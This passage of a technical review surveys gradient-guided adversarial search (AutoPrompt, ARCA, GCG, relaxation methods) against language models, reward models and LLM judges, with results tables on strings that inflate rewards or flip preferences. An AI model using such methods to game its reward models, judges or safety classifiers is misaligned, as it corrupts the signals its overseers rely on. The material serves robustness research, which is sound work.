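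RoBERTa's best prompt for reviews was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". This text isn't natural English, yet it improved accuracy on reviews not used in the search. Strange strings can evidently push a model towards either correct or wrong answers, depending on the search objective.

Shin and colleagues reported that when the labelled examples were unbalanced, AutoPrompt's prompts often just made the most common label more likely. They also described the method as sometimes brittle, which they attributed to its greedy search through a very large set of phrases.

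### ARCA: searching over prompts and outputs together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to discover surprising behaviour before a model's release, such as a French prompt that leads to English text. Their method, ARCA, searches for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ at once:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\;\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x).$$

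Here $\phi$ measures how well the pair matches the behaviour of interest, and the second term favours outputs that the language model would produce. ARCA goes through the positions of $x$ and $o$ in turn. Like AutoPrompt, it ranks the whole vocabulary for one position, computes the exact objective for the top $k$ tokens, and picks the best. Jones and colleagues changed the ranking method in two ways.

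First-order estimates are inaccurate over long distances. AutoPrompt takes the gradient only at the current token, whereas ARCA addresses this problem by trying several random tokens at that position and averaging their gradients. The four-token example from the previous section shows why this can help. The gradient at the current token $a$ was $(2,1)$, which ranked $b$ first although it was the worst replacement. The average of the gradients at all four tokens is $(0.875,1)$, which gives estimated gains of 0.875 for $b$, about 0.94 for $c$ and 1 for $d$, against true gains of 0.5, 1.125 and 1. The averaged gradient still wrongly ranks $d$ above $c$, but it correctly ranks $b$ last.

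The other change concerns output tokens. An output token's embedding affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, and the gradient captures this effect. But the gradient doesn't measure how likely the token itself is to follow the earlier ones. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is zero. ARCA therefore adds a forward pass, which gives the exact probability of every vocabulary token at the token's position. A search against a reward model doesn't need this step, because the reward model takes the whole response as input. The step would be needed if the attacker also rewarded fluency, as measured by a language model's probabilities.

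Jones and colleagues tested the optimisers by searching for prompts that make GPT-2 produce a given three-token comment. Among comments for which at least one search succeeded, ARCA found a prompt 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, a relaxation method, 4%. Because the output was fixed, ARCA's whole advantage over AutoPrompt came from averaging the gradients. The gap was narrower when the required output was a US senator's name, with ARCA succeeding 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When the search had to find both a harmless prompt and a toxic completion for it, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did.

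In this last experiment, Jones and colleagues needed a measure of toxicity for $\phi$. When they used a neural toxicity classifier, the search returned text that fooled the classifier instead of text with the behaviour they were looking for. They replaced it with a much cruder measure, which runs the classifier on each token separately and adds up the log-probabilities. This measure ignores word order and context, but that also leaves the search fewer odd combinations to exploit. Although nobody had set out to attack the classifier, the search exposed its errors by optimising against its output.

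### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient as a way to make chat models comply with requests they refuse. Nothing in the algorithm depends on that purpose. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how language models respond to gibberish, writes it for a general loss, and putting $-R$ in place of the loss gives a version that maximises any score $R$:

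```
Input:  tokens x[1..n], editable positions I, score R,
        shortlist size k, batch size B, number of steps T

repeat T times:
    for every position i in I and every vocabulary token v:
        g[i,v] = derivative of R(x) with respect to
                 entry v of the one-hot vector at position i
    for every position i in I:
        S[i] = the k tokens v with the largest g[i,v]
    for b = 1 to B:
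        y[b] = a copy of x
        i    = a position drawn at random from I
        y[b][i] = a token drawn at random from S[i]
    x = whichever of y[1], ..., y[B] has the highest R

return x
```

Each position has its own shortlist, so the search can ignore the current token's value of $g$. The algorithm draws from the shortlist at random, so a token's rank within it doesn't matter. This suits the estimate, which Cardoso and colleagues found to be better at identifying a promising part of the vocabulary than at ranking the tokens within it.

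GCG differs from AutoPrompt in one respect, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* calls "seemingly minor". AutoPrompt chooses a position first and then compares tokens for that position only. GCG draws candidates from all editable positions and uses their actual scores to choose both the position and the token. The two methods need the same compute if they score the same number of strings, because a single backward pass covers every position. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) explains that nearly all the compute goes to the $B$ forward passes that score the candidates.

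Spreading candidates across positions can make a search step more likely to improve the score. Suppose only 3 of a string's 20 positions have any useful swaps, and at those positions one shortlisted token in 50 raises the score. If AutoPrompt picks a position at random and tests 512 tokens there, it has a 15% chance of picking a useful position. At any other position, no swap raises the score. GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all 20 positions, so about 77 fall on the three useful ones, which gives a 79% chance of at least one improvement.

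Roth and colleagues describe an earlier attack on machine translation, from 2020, that shortlisted the best swaps across a whole document and then ran the model on each. GCG adds a separate shortlist for every position and draws swaps from these shortlists at random.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) compared GCG with other methods on the harmless task of finding a short prefix that makes a language model produce a chosen next word. GCG did better than every other method tested when the prefix was longer than three tokens. Each GCG run took 34 steps and scored 768 candidates per step, or about 26,000 strings in total. Another method built the prefix backwards and tested every token in the vocabulary each time it added one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that method would need more forward passes to choose a single token than GCG used in a whole run.

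The table sets out how the five methods choose a swap.

| Method | Swaps considered in one step | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | All characters at all positions | Sum of first-order estimates |
| Universal triggers | Shortlist for one position, left to right | Actual loss on a batch |
| AutoPrompt | Shortlist for one position | Actual loss on a batch |
| ARCA | Shortlist for one position, from averaged gradients | Actual objective |
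| GCG | Random sample from the shortlists of all positions | Actual score |

### Local optima and loops

All five methods build up a string one edit at a time, so they can miss improvements that need two edits at once. Suppose the names of real cities score well, and "New York" scores higher than "Los Angeles". Swapping one word of "Los Angeles" for its counterpart in "New York" gives "New Angeles" or "Los York", both of which score badly. "Los Angeles" is a local optimum, meaning a string that no single swap improves.

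GCG can sometimes escape a local optimum. The last line of its loop takes the best new candidate without comparing it with the current string, so the search moves on even if every candidate is worse. The final string may therefore score lower than an earlier one, but an attacker can avoid that loss by saving the best string seen so far. A worse problem is that the search may leave a local optimum and then go straight back. Christian and colleagues, who adapted GCG to reward models, found that it was prone to such loops on strings of two to five tokens.

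The problem is worst for short strings, partly because they have fewer candidates. With two positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, there are only 512 candidates, so a batch of 512 random draws has a 63% chance of including any particular one, such as the string the search just left. With 20 positions there are 5,120 candidates, and the chance falls to about 10%. Christian and colleagues fixed the problem by adopting changes from a later variant called Faster-GCG. Another simple remedy is to keep a list of visited strings and skip them.

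On longer strings, the usual problem is that different runs give different results. Cardoso and colleagues measured this on 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. For each feature, they ran GCG several times from the same text and compared how strongly the final strings activated it. The typical gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

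Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that trigger searches restarted from several random strings all ended with a similar loss, which they took to mean that many effective triggers exist. Beam search gave them little or no benefit against classifiers but helped considerably against the model that selected answers from paragraphs. The targets probably account for much of the difference. Many words can push a film-review classifier toward the one error the attack needs, while some features in Gemma respond to a single token. When GCG fails on a scoring model, a few restarts take little compute and can show whether the search was merely unlucky.

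ADAPT, the fix that Cardoso and colleagues proposed, replaces the arbitrary starting text with the results of several separate beam searches, which build strings from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then improves the strings in separate groups. Each group reserves places for its own best strings, so slight variants of one early success cannot displace all the others. About half of the rounds use GCG's gradient shortlist to choose changes, and the rest use the language model's predictions. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features, even though GCG had six parallel attempts at each.

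Cardoso and colleagues tested whether penalising unnatural text would steer GCG away from poor local optima, but stronger penalties made the results worse. They also compared GCG, which keeps the length of its starting string, with EPO, an extension that can insert and delete tokens. GCG reached the higher activation on 63.2% of the features. They attribute this to EPO filling its population with near-copies of one string, so the result is weak evidence about whether a variable length is useful in itself.

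*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses GCG to reconstruct ordinary prompts. It begins the search from a warm start, a text that already partly achieves the goal, and also experiments with removing tokens from the vocabulary.

### Strings that change when someone types them

The remaining problem is that GCG searches over token IDs, but most people who use a model send it text. If the search settles on the tokens "hel" and "lo", the text is "hello", which the tokeniser may encode as a single, different token. The model then receives a sequence that the search never scored and that may score much lower.

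When Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, they dealt with this by converting the trigger to text and splitting it into tokens again after each replacement. They reported that the problem rarely affected the search, but their triggers were only three to six tokens long. Longer strings have more places where neighbouring tokens can merge.

Later implementations of GCG convert each candidate to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, points out that earlier programs checked only the edited part, and so missed merges between its first or last token and the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, checking the whole text caught on average 2% more invalid strings than the existing filters did. The problem affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that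 had passed the old filters could not be produced by typing.

This matters more when the scoring model receives text than when it receives tokens. A safety classifier usually receives text from users, so a token sequence that changes when its text is tokenised again is useless for getting past it. A reward model used in training scores the output of a policy, which produces tokens directly. If both models use the same vocabulary and the training program passes tokens on without converting them to text, the policy can output "hel" and "lo" as the separate tokens the search found.

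## What does the search find in reward models?

Applying greedy coordinate gradient to a reward model requires little more than a new loss function. It is harder to tell whether the high scores the search finds are errors. Before using gradient-guided search, Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt to see which ones scored high.

The experiments used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

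### Every one-token answer

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. For the 2-billion-parameter model, which is based on Gemma 2, the average score was about −5.3 and the best token, "LOVE", scored 4.56. The tokens "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE", "bliss" and "sonder" scored nearly as high. "Sonder" was coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, based on Llama 3.2, gave its highest score to "freedom".

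The two models differed more in what they scored lowest. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, and the Gemma model to slurs, profanities and words for violence. Both lists also included ordinary names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is because such names appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training.

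The rarity claim holds up well for one-token answers, since nothing near the top of either list is gibberish. The oddest high-scoring token is probably the Llama model's ".life", which looks like a code fragment but is still on topic.

The scores do contain smaller errors. Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones. This could be partly because positive words are more common, but the effect remained in five of the ten models after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. It remained in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

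They also compared the models' rankings with people's, which required no search. Visitors to a website, 12,515 in all, had ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation between the visitors and a reward model was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For a question about the greatest thing ever, five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Some disagreement was to be expected, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and the site asked a slightly different question, but "Sports bra" is still a strange answer.

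Reward models also differ consistently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored words on 54 prompts with the same ten models. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models show the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training. A reward model's score for an answer therefore seems to depend partly on the probability its base model assigned to that answer. This may help explain why the top answers are on topic, and suggests the highest-scoring string for one reward model won't necessarily be the highest-scoring for another.

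### Longer strings

Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, and scoring them all at 1,000 per second would take two years. Christian and colleagues therefore ran a modified GCG on the 2-billion-parameter model to search for longer answers.

GCG minimises a loss, and they used the squared error of the reward. With a target reward $r^*$, the loss for a response $y$ and its gradient are

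$$\mathcal{L}(y)=\big(r^*-R(x,y)\big)^2,\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=-2\big(r^*-R(x,y)\big)\nabla R.$$

If the target is higher than any reward the search can reach, reducing the loss is the same as raising the reward. The factor $2(r^*-R)$ is the same for every token and position, so the gradient shortlists are the same as for the reward itself. If the target were too low, the loss would rise again once the reward passed it. A search for the lowest-scoring strings uses a target far below the current reward.

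Christian and colleagues also used the Faster-GCG changes that keep short searches from looping, because a search stuck in a loop would give too low an estimate of the maximum reward. The table gives the highest and lowest scores for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | Answers searched | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever, in one word | All single tokens | 4.56 | −9.63 |
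| Greatest thing ever, in one word | Two or three tokens, by GCG | 9.45 | −12.59 |
| Best thing ever | Longer strings, by GCG | 9.68 | −16.97 |
| Worst thing ever | Longer strings, by GCG | 7.67 | −15.96 |

The three-token string that scored 9.45 consists of two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop. Asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, the formatting language that most chatbots use. Another string, "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side, scored 9.05.

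The longer strings are ungrammatical but mostly on topic. The one that scored 9.68 starts with "Ultimate answer & undervalued", then names authentic love, and ends with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Emoji were common among the highest-scoring strings. Answers saying that the question is subjective scored well on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, especially "worst".

Some strings contain claims of expertise or success. A reply to the "worst" prompt opens with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!", and it scored 7.52. The search had no instruction to try such claims. It started from a row of x's and kept whatever raised the reward, so the claims must raise the model's reward somewhat, at least in that context.

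The lowest-scoring long strings were made of code fragments. The search that produced one of them started from a list of the best single tokens, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss", and ended at −16.25. Ordinary words could also lower the score. The name of a religious group appeared in very low-scoring short strings for both the "greatest" and "worst" prompts, so being a bad answer to a positive question does not fully explain the name's low scores.

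### When is a high score an error?

The search clearly raised the reward, but it is less clear whether it found adversarial inputs, because a reward is high or low only relative to other responses to the same prompt. Christian and colleagues do not give scores for good full-length answers. If a clear, friendly paragraph about the best thing ever scored 12, the garbled string, which scored 9.68, would have only a 9% chance of being preferred to it under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model's error would be small. If the paragraph scored 5, the string's chance would be 99%, and the model would be badly wrong.

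For the same reason, the table's rows for different prompts can't be compared. The rise from 9.45 to 9.68 isn't evidence that longer strings do slightly better, because the prompt also changed.

The pairwise test that Bukharin and colleagues use would settle the matter. Here, someone would compare the search's string with a competent answer to the same prompt, without seeing the scores. Repeating the comparison with several competent answers also helps, since one of them might have an unusually low score for reasons specific to that answer.

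One pair in the study comes close to this test. The token "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 with asterisks around it. Taken literally, that gap means 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. A preference that strong is unlikely when both answers are the same word, even if some people like bold text. The pair suggests that the model overvalues formatting, but it doesn't show that nonsense outscores a good answer.

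One of the longer searches also started from a sensible reply that there is no objectively best thing and everyone has their own preferences. The search turned it into a garbled version that includes "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" and scored 9.34. The original probably scored lower, which would make this a clear error by the reward model, but the published table gives only the final score.

Christian and colleagues' searches work well for their purpose, which is to learn what reward models value. They provide limited evidence about robustness because they cover only one small model and a handful of strings. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports extreme scores for text that readers would recognise as gibberish, but it finds the text by reinforcement learning rather than gradient-guided search.

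### Making a rejected answer win

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones. They used only prompts on which every model they tested scored the chosen response highest. The search then edited a rejected response and succeeded if the edited version outscored the chosen response.

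Tamber and colleagues compared three ways of proposing edits. The first used HotFlip's first-order estimates to choose token swaps. The second made simple changes without gradients, such as inserting a character or deleting a word. The third used a masked language model, which predicts missing words, to propose swaps that suit the context. Each step of the search scored 256 edited versions and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

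| Reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | Simple edits | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Tamber and colleagues, 3B | 95.3% (94) | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.3% (230) | 86.0% (198) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 68.3% (308) | 57.3% (347) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 88.0% (166) | 84.0% (215) | 93.7% (118) |

These results are strong evidence against the search claim. Even the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, the hardest to attack, failed on more than two-thirds of the responses under gradient-guided swaps. Skywork trained its models on 26 million preference pairs, far more than Tamber and colleagues used. The extra data may have slowed attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter model was easier to attack, so larger size did not reliably protect the models.

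Gradient-guided swaps were only slightly better than simple edits on most of the reward models, and the masked language model beat them on all four. A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain this, because the same program's gradient-guided swaps needed only 16 steps on average against a dense retriever, compared with 63 for simple edits. Perhaps reward models penalise garbled text, so a swap with a good first-order estimate often loses on fluency what it gains elsewhere. Swaps that fit the context would avoid that penalty. Cardoso and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma, where a language model suggested some useful swaps that the gradient had ranked near the bottom.

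A successful attack is a real error only if the edited response is still worse than the chosen one. In one published example, the chosen response refuses a hateful request and the rejected response complies. The search left the first five steps of the harmful instructions unchanged and edited the rest. After 371 gradient-guided swaps, the whole response outscored the refusal, even though its second half was close to nonsense. This is plainly an error, since the response still contained harmful instructions.

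The version edited by the masked language model needed 195 swaps, some of which added warnings that the content was dangerous or illegal. The response was still bad, but its score may partly reflect a real change in meaning. Such changes could account for some of the masked model's higher success rate, so the gradient-guided results are clearer evidence of reward model error, even though their success rates are lower.

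Random changes were much less effective than searches. On the model that Tamber and colleagues trained, inserting an unrelated sentence into the chosen response raised its reward only 2.3% of the time. This fits the claim that changes that raise the reward are rare, at least for this kind of change. A search can still find them because it discards the additions that don't help and builds on the ones that do.

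The number of candidates a search tries also affects how often it succeeds. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with simple edits, a search that scored up to about 8,000 versions of each text succeeded 72% of the time, and one that could score sixteen times as many succeeded 99.7% of the time. If a short search fails against a reward model, a longer one may still succeed.

Some developers use a language model as a judge, which gives its verdict in words instead of a reward. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) adapts GCG to find suffixes that sway these verdicts. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) uses GCG as a comparison for its own attack, and collects 70 suffixes of only three tokens that make "YES" the judge's most likely verdict. It describes GCG as the stronger worst-case attack, but its own strings as more realistic for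 training because a language model is likely to produce their tokens.

### Paraphrasing until the preference flips

Most of the strings described so far don't read as natural English. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead uses gradients to choose which words to paraphrase, so the text still reads naturally. It starts with a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly and tries to reverse the ranking without changing the meaning of either response.

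In each round, the method computes the gradient of the reward difference with respect to every token's embedding. It then measures the length of each gradient:

$$\text{importance}(t_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big)\big\rVert_2.$$

The language model GPT-4o rewrites each response at its five most important positions, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The process stops when the losing response scores at least as high as the winning one, or after 15 rounds.

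This is a much weaker use of the gradient than in GCG. The length of the gradient shows where a small change could matter most, but the first-order estimate for a particular word also needs the direction, which is never given to GPT-4o. The method also accepts every rewrite, even one that widens the gap. Over 15 rounds, a pair that starts close to a tie can flip by chance. Measuring how much the gradient contributes would require a comparison run that paraphrases randomly chosen words for the same number of rounds.

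The study tested four reward models on two sets of pairs. One set came from Anthropic's data on harmless responses, and the other from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. The flip rates cover only the pairs that a model ranked correctly at the start.

| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct at start | Harmlessness: flipped | TruthfulQA: correct at start | TruthfulQA: flipped |
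|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 63.6% | 27.7% |

Flip rates ranged from 27.7% to 64.1% and were generally higher where the model had ranked fewer pairs correctly before paraphrasing. Three of the models ranked most of the original TruthfulQA pairs incorrectly. Many of the pairs they ranked correctly may have had narrow margins, which small changes in wording could reverse. High flip rates in these cases probably reflect the model's poor grasp of the task as much as its sensitivity to wording.

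The flips are errors only if people would still prefer the original winner, and the study relies mainly on its instructions to GPT-4o to ensure this. In one example about drinking, the paraphrased winner keeps its advice but becomes chattier and opens with "Wow". A reader might like it a little less, but probably not enough to prefer the other response, which says it is good to hear that the user enjoys drinking.

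The study also tested a method that needs no gradient. Adding a stock warning to the better response and a stock endorsement to the worse one reversed the model's preference in 24% to 99% of the correctly ranked pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The endorsements resemble the self-praise that GCG found in the 2-billion-parameter model. The warnings are a less fair test, because adding a statement that a response is harmful or misleading arguably makes the response worse.

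To repair the flipped preferences, the study trained sparse autoencoders on the reward models' internal vectors and used the resulting features in two methods. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activations rise most in altered text. Residual correction uses all the features to learn a small adjustment to the reward. Neither method changes the reward model's weights.

On the paraphrased harmlessness pairs, feature steering restored the correct order in 26% to 44% of cases and residual correction in 21% to 65%. Feature steering also made the models misrank 8% to 23% of the unaltered pairs they had previously ranked correctly, and residual correction 2% to 15%. Feature steering reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%, while residual correction left it unchanged. Residual correction worked much better against the stock phrases, restoring the correct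 order in 81% to 100% of the harmlessness pairs on the three models without a planted backdoor and 92% on Poisoned-Reward 7B.

A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for the paraphrase results. On the harmlessness pairs, suppressing 200 randomly chosen features in Poisoned-Reward 7B restored 34.8% of the flipped preferences, compared with 35.4% for the selected features. This may be because the attack stops as soon as the losing response catches up, so many of the flipped pairs are probably near-ties, and almost any change to the scores will restore some of the original preferences.

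## How much does the restriction to real tokens weaken the search?

The attacks on reward models described so far all had to produce real text. An attacker who could feed the model arbitrary vectors might reach higher scores, and the difference would show how much the discreteness of text protects the model. The best possible score can't be lower with arbitrary vectors, since they include the embeddings of real tokens, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how many tokens the attacker can add.

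### A smaller set that is still enormous

A real token's embedding is also a mixture, one with all its weight on a single token. Any mixture is in turn one of the vectors that an attacker with a free choice could pick. For a given number of positions, the highest attainable scores must therefore satisfy

$$R^*_{\text{tokens}}\;\le\;R^*_{\text{mixtures}}\;\le\;R^*_{\text{free vectors}}.$$

The earlier four-token example shows how different the two gaps can be. Its score is $R(e)=2e_1+e_2-1.5\,e_1^2$, and the best token is $c$, with embedding (0.5, 0.5) and score 1.125. The best mixture, at (1/3, 2/3), scores 1.167, only slightly more. A free vector's score has no limit because it keeps rising with $e_2$. Real reward models need not behave like this formula, but only a free vector can ever leave the region where the embeddings lie.

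The inequality compares the best inputs that exist, which a search may not find, so a good search over tokens can still find a better input than a poor search over vectors.

Counting bits gives some idea of how much freedom the attacker loses. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so 100 tokens offer about 1,700 bits of choice. A single free vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens, according to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). Language models can use much of this capacity, and the most successful one reproduced 1,568 tokens of text from one optimised vector. A follow-up study, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), found that models lose some of their ability on other tasks when they read such a vector in place of the text, so the vector doesn't work like a summary.

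An attacker restricted to real tokens may still have enough choice, since even a tiny proportion of all 100-token strings is a huge number. But it's possible that no string might work, because a reward model might give every bad response a low score whatever the attacker adds.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control an attacker gets from changing input vectors freely and from replacing real tokens. In the main comparison, he tried to make a language model with 70 million parameters and 512-dimensional embeddings continue a text with randomly chosen tokens. Changing one input vector freely let him dictate about 24 output tokens, while replacing real tokens took about 8 input tokens for each output token. One free vector therefore gave as much control as about 200 real tokens.

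The difference in bits would predict an even larger gap, since each vector held 8,192 bits and each token fewer than 16, a ratio of about 525. Real tokens were therefore more effective per bit, which Fort thinks makes sense because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. He still calls tokenisation "a very powerful defense" in one sense, because it drastically shrinks the space that the attacker controls.

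The restriction to real tokens limits the attacker at each position, but an attacker can often add more positions. At the rate Fort measured, 100 input tokens would let an attacker choose about 12 output tokens exactly, whereas an attack on a reward model only has to move one score past a threshold. The comparison is rough, because Fort didn't test reward models. His token search also made just one pass through the positions, trying the whole vocabulary at each, so a better search might have needed fewer input tokens.

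Eliciting a likely output takes fewer prompt tokens than eliciting a random one. *What's the Magic Word?* searched for short prompts that would make a language model produce the actual next word in passages from Wikipedia. It found a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer more than 97% of the time.

The bit count does become a real barrier when the attacker demands an exact text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given string. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, it never found a prompt shorter than the string. This is expected because, with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, and each prompt produces only one output. At most one random string in 50,000 can therefore have a shorter prompt. Requiring a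 high reward is much less restrictive, because a great many strings could earn one.

### Turning mixtures back into tokens

Gradient ascent works best on continuous inputs, so one way to search is to optimise a mixture at each position and convert it into tokens at the end. Let $p_{i,v}$ be the weight on token $v$ at position $i$. For a problem $q$ and a flawed solution $\tau$, the attacker maximises

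$$R\big(q,\;\tau\oplus e(p)\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i H(p_i),\qquad H(p_i)=-\sum_v p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v},$$

where $e(p)$ is the list of mixtures and $\oplus$ means inserting them into the text. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the weight spreads. It is zero if one token has all the weight, and about 11.8 if 128,000 tokens share it equally. The attacker starts with a small $\lambda$, so that the search can explore mixtures, and raises it until each position has nearly all its weight on one token.

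Without the entropy term, conversion can lose what the search gained. In the four-token example, the best mixture could be one third $b$ and two thirds $d$. Picking the heavier token gives $d$, which scores 1, although $c$ scores 1.125. Two thirds $c$ and one third $d$ produce exactly the same vector, but picking the heavier token then gives $c$. The model receives the same input from both mixtures, so the reward does not favor the one that converts better.

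A drawback of the entropy term is that it tends to lock in early choices. Suppose one position has settled on a token, and moving weight to another token would raise the reward in proportion to the weight moved, by 0.1 if all of it moved. With $\lambda=0.1$, the gradient pushes the weight back to the old token unless at least 27% has already moved. With $\lambda=0.0001$, there is practically no such barrier. The result of a search that raises $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 therefore depends heavily on which tokens have the most weight when the barriers appear.

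Random noise helps the search to try other tokens. GBDA, the relaxation method that did worst in Jones and colleagues' comparison, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). At each step it replaces the weights with a noisy version,

$$\tilde p_{i,v}=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_{i,u}+g_{i,u})/T\big)},$$

where the $g_{i,v}$ are random draws from a bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. At a low temperature nearly all of it falls on one token, so the model reads something close to real text even during the search. This technique is known as Gumbel-softmax.

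After optimising the weights, the attacker draws real tokens from them. A single draw may produce a weak attack, so *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) draws repeatedly until it finds a sentence that damages the translation more.

GCG avoids the conversion because every candidate it scores already consists of real tokens. This can determine whether a search works at all. Researchers who study image models often search for the image that most activates a chosen neuron, a technique called "dreaming". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that nobody had made it work for language models, because their inputs are discrete. They succeeded by extending GCG, so discrete inputs had hindered the earlier methods without making dreaming impossible.

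### One free vector against a hundred tokens

Tiwari and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for reward models. Their main target was Skywork-1.5B, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that estimates the chance of a solution ending in the right answer. They took flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and appended the same single free vector to each. This raised the average reward substantially.

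They then repeated the search with real tokens, using Gumbel-softmax and the entropy term for 1,000 steps. They ran the search on eight solutions from AIME 2024 and tested the resulting strings on eight from AIME 2025. The table shows the average rewards; for AIME 2024, it gives the best value reached during the search.

| Reward model | Solutions | No tokens added | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
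|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | AIME 2024 (search) | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B | AIME 2025 (test) | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | AIME 2024 (search) | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B | AIME 2025 (test) | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME 2024 (search) | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME 2025 (test) | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

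On Skywork-1.5B, restricting the search to real tokens weakened it considerably with one token but very little with 100. One real token raised the reward by only 0.052. With 100 real tokens, the reward reached 0.954. Because this reward is a probability and can't exceed 1, vectors not restricted to real tokens could have added at most 0.046.

The 100-token string also worked on solutions that weren't used in the search, so its effect didn't depend on quirks of the original eight. The strings the search found consisted mostly of formatting and of connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They didn't correct anything in the solutions, so the high rewards were clearly errors.

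Tiwari and colleagues also measured how the reward changes as the added tokens' vectors shift. The region of high reward around the 100-token string was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. A wide region makes it easier to convert a mixture into real tokens, because landing slightly off the optimum reduces the reward only a little.

The two larger models are harder to interpret. On the AIME 2024 solutions used for the search, Skywork-7B's reward never rose above 0.352, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's ended below its starting value at every length. On the test solutions, neither model's reward rose by more than 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork-7B's size helped it resist the search. They attribute the Qwen model's resistance to their use of its lowest step score as the reward, since an edit that raises one step's score may lower another's.

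However, the search itself may have failed. On Skywork-7B, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, and one token did worse than none. On the Qwen model, adding one token cut the reward on the AIME 2024 solutions from 0.658 to 0.355, although an innocuous token such as a line break would probably have changed it much less. A one-token search doesn't need a gradient, because trying every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 on eight solutions takes about a million evaluations and finds the true maximum.

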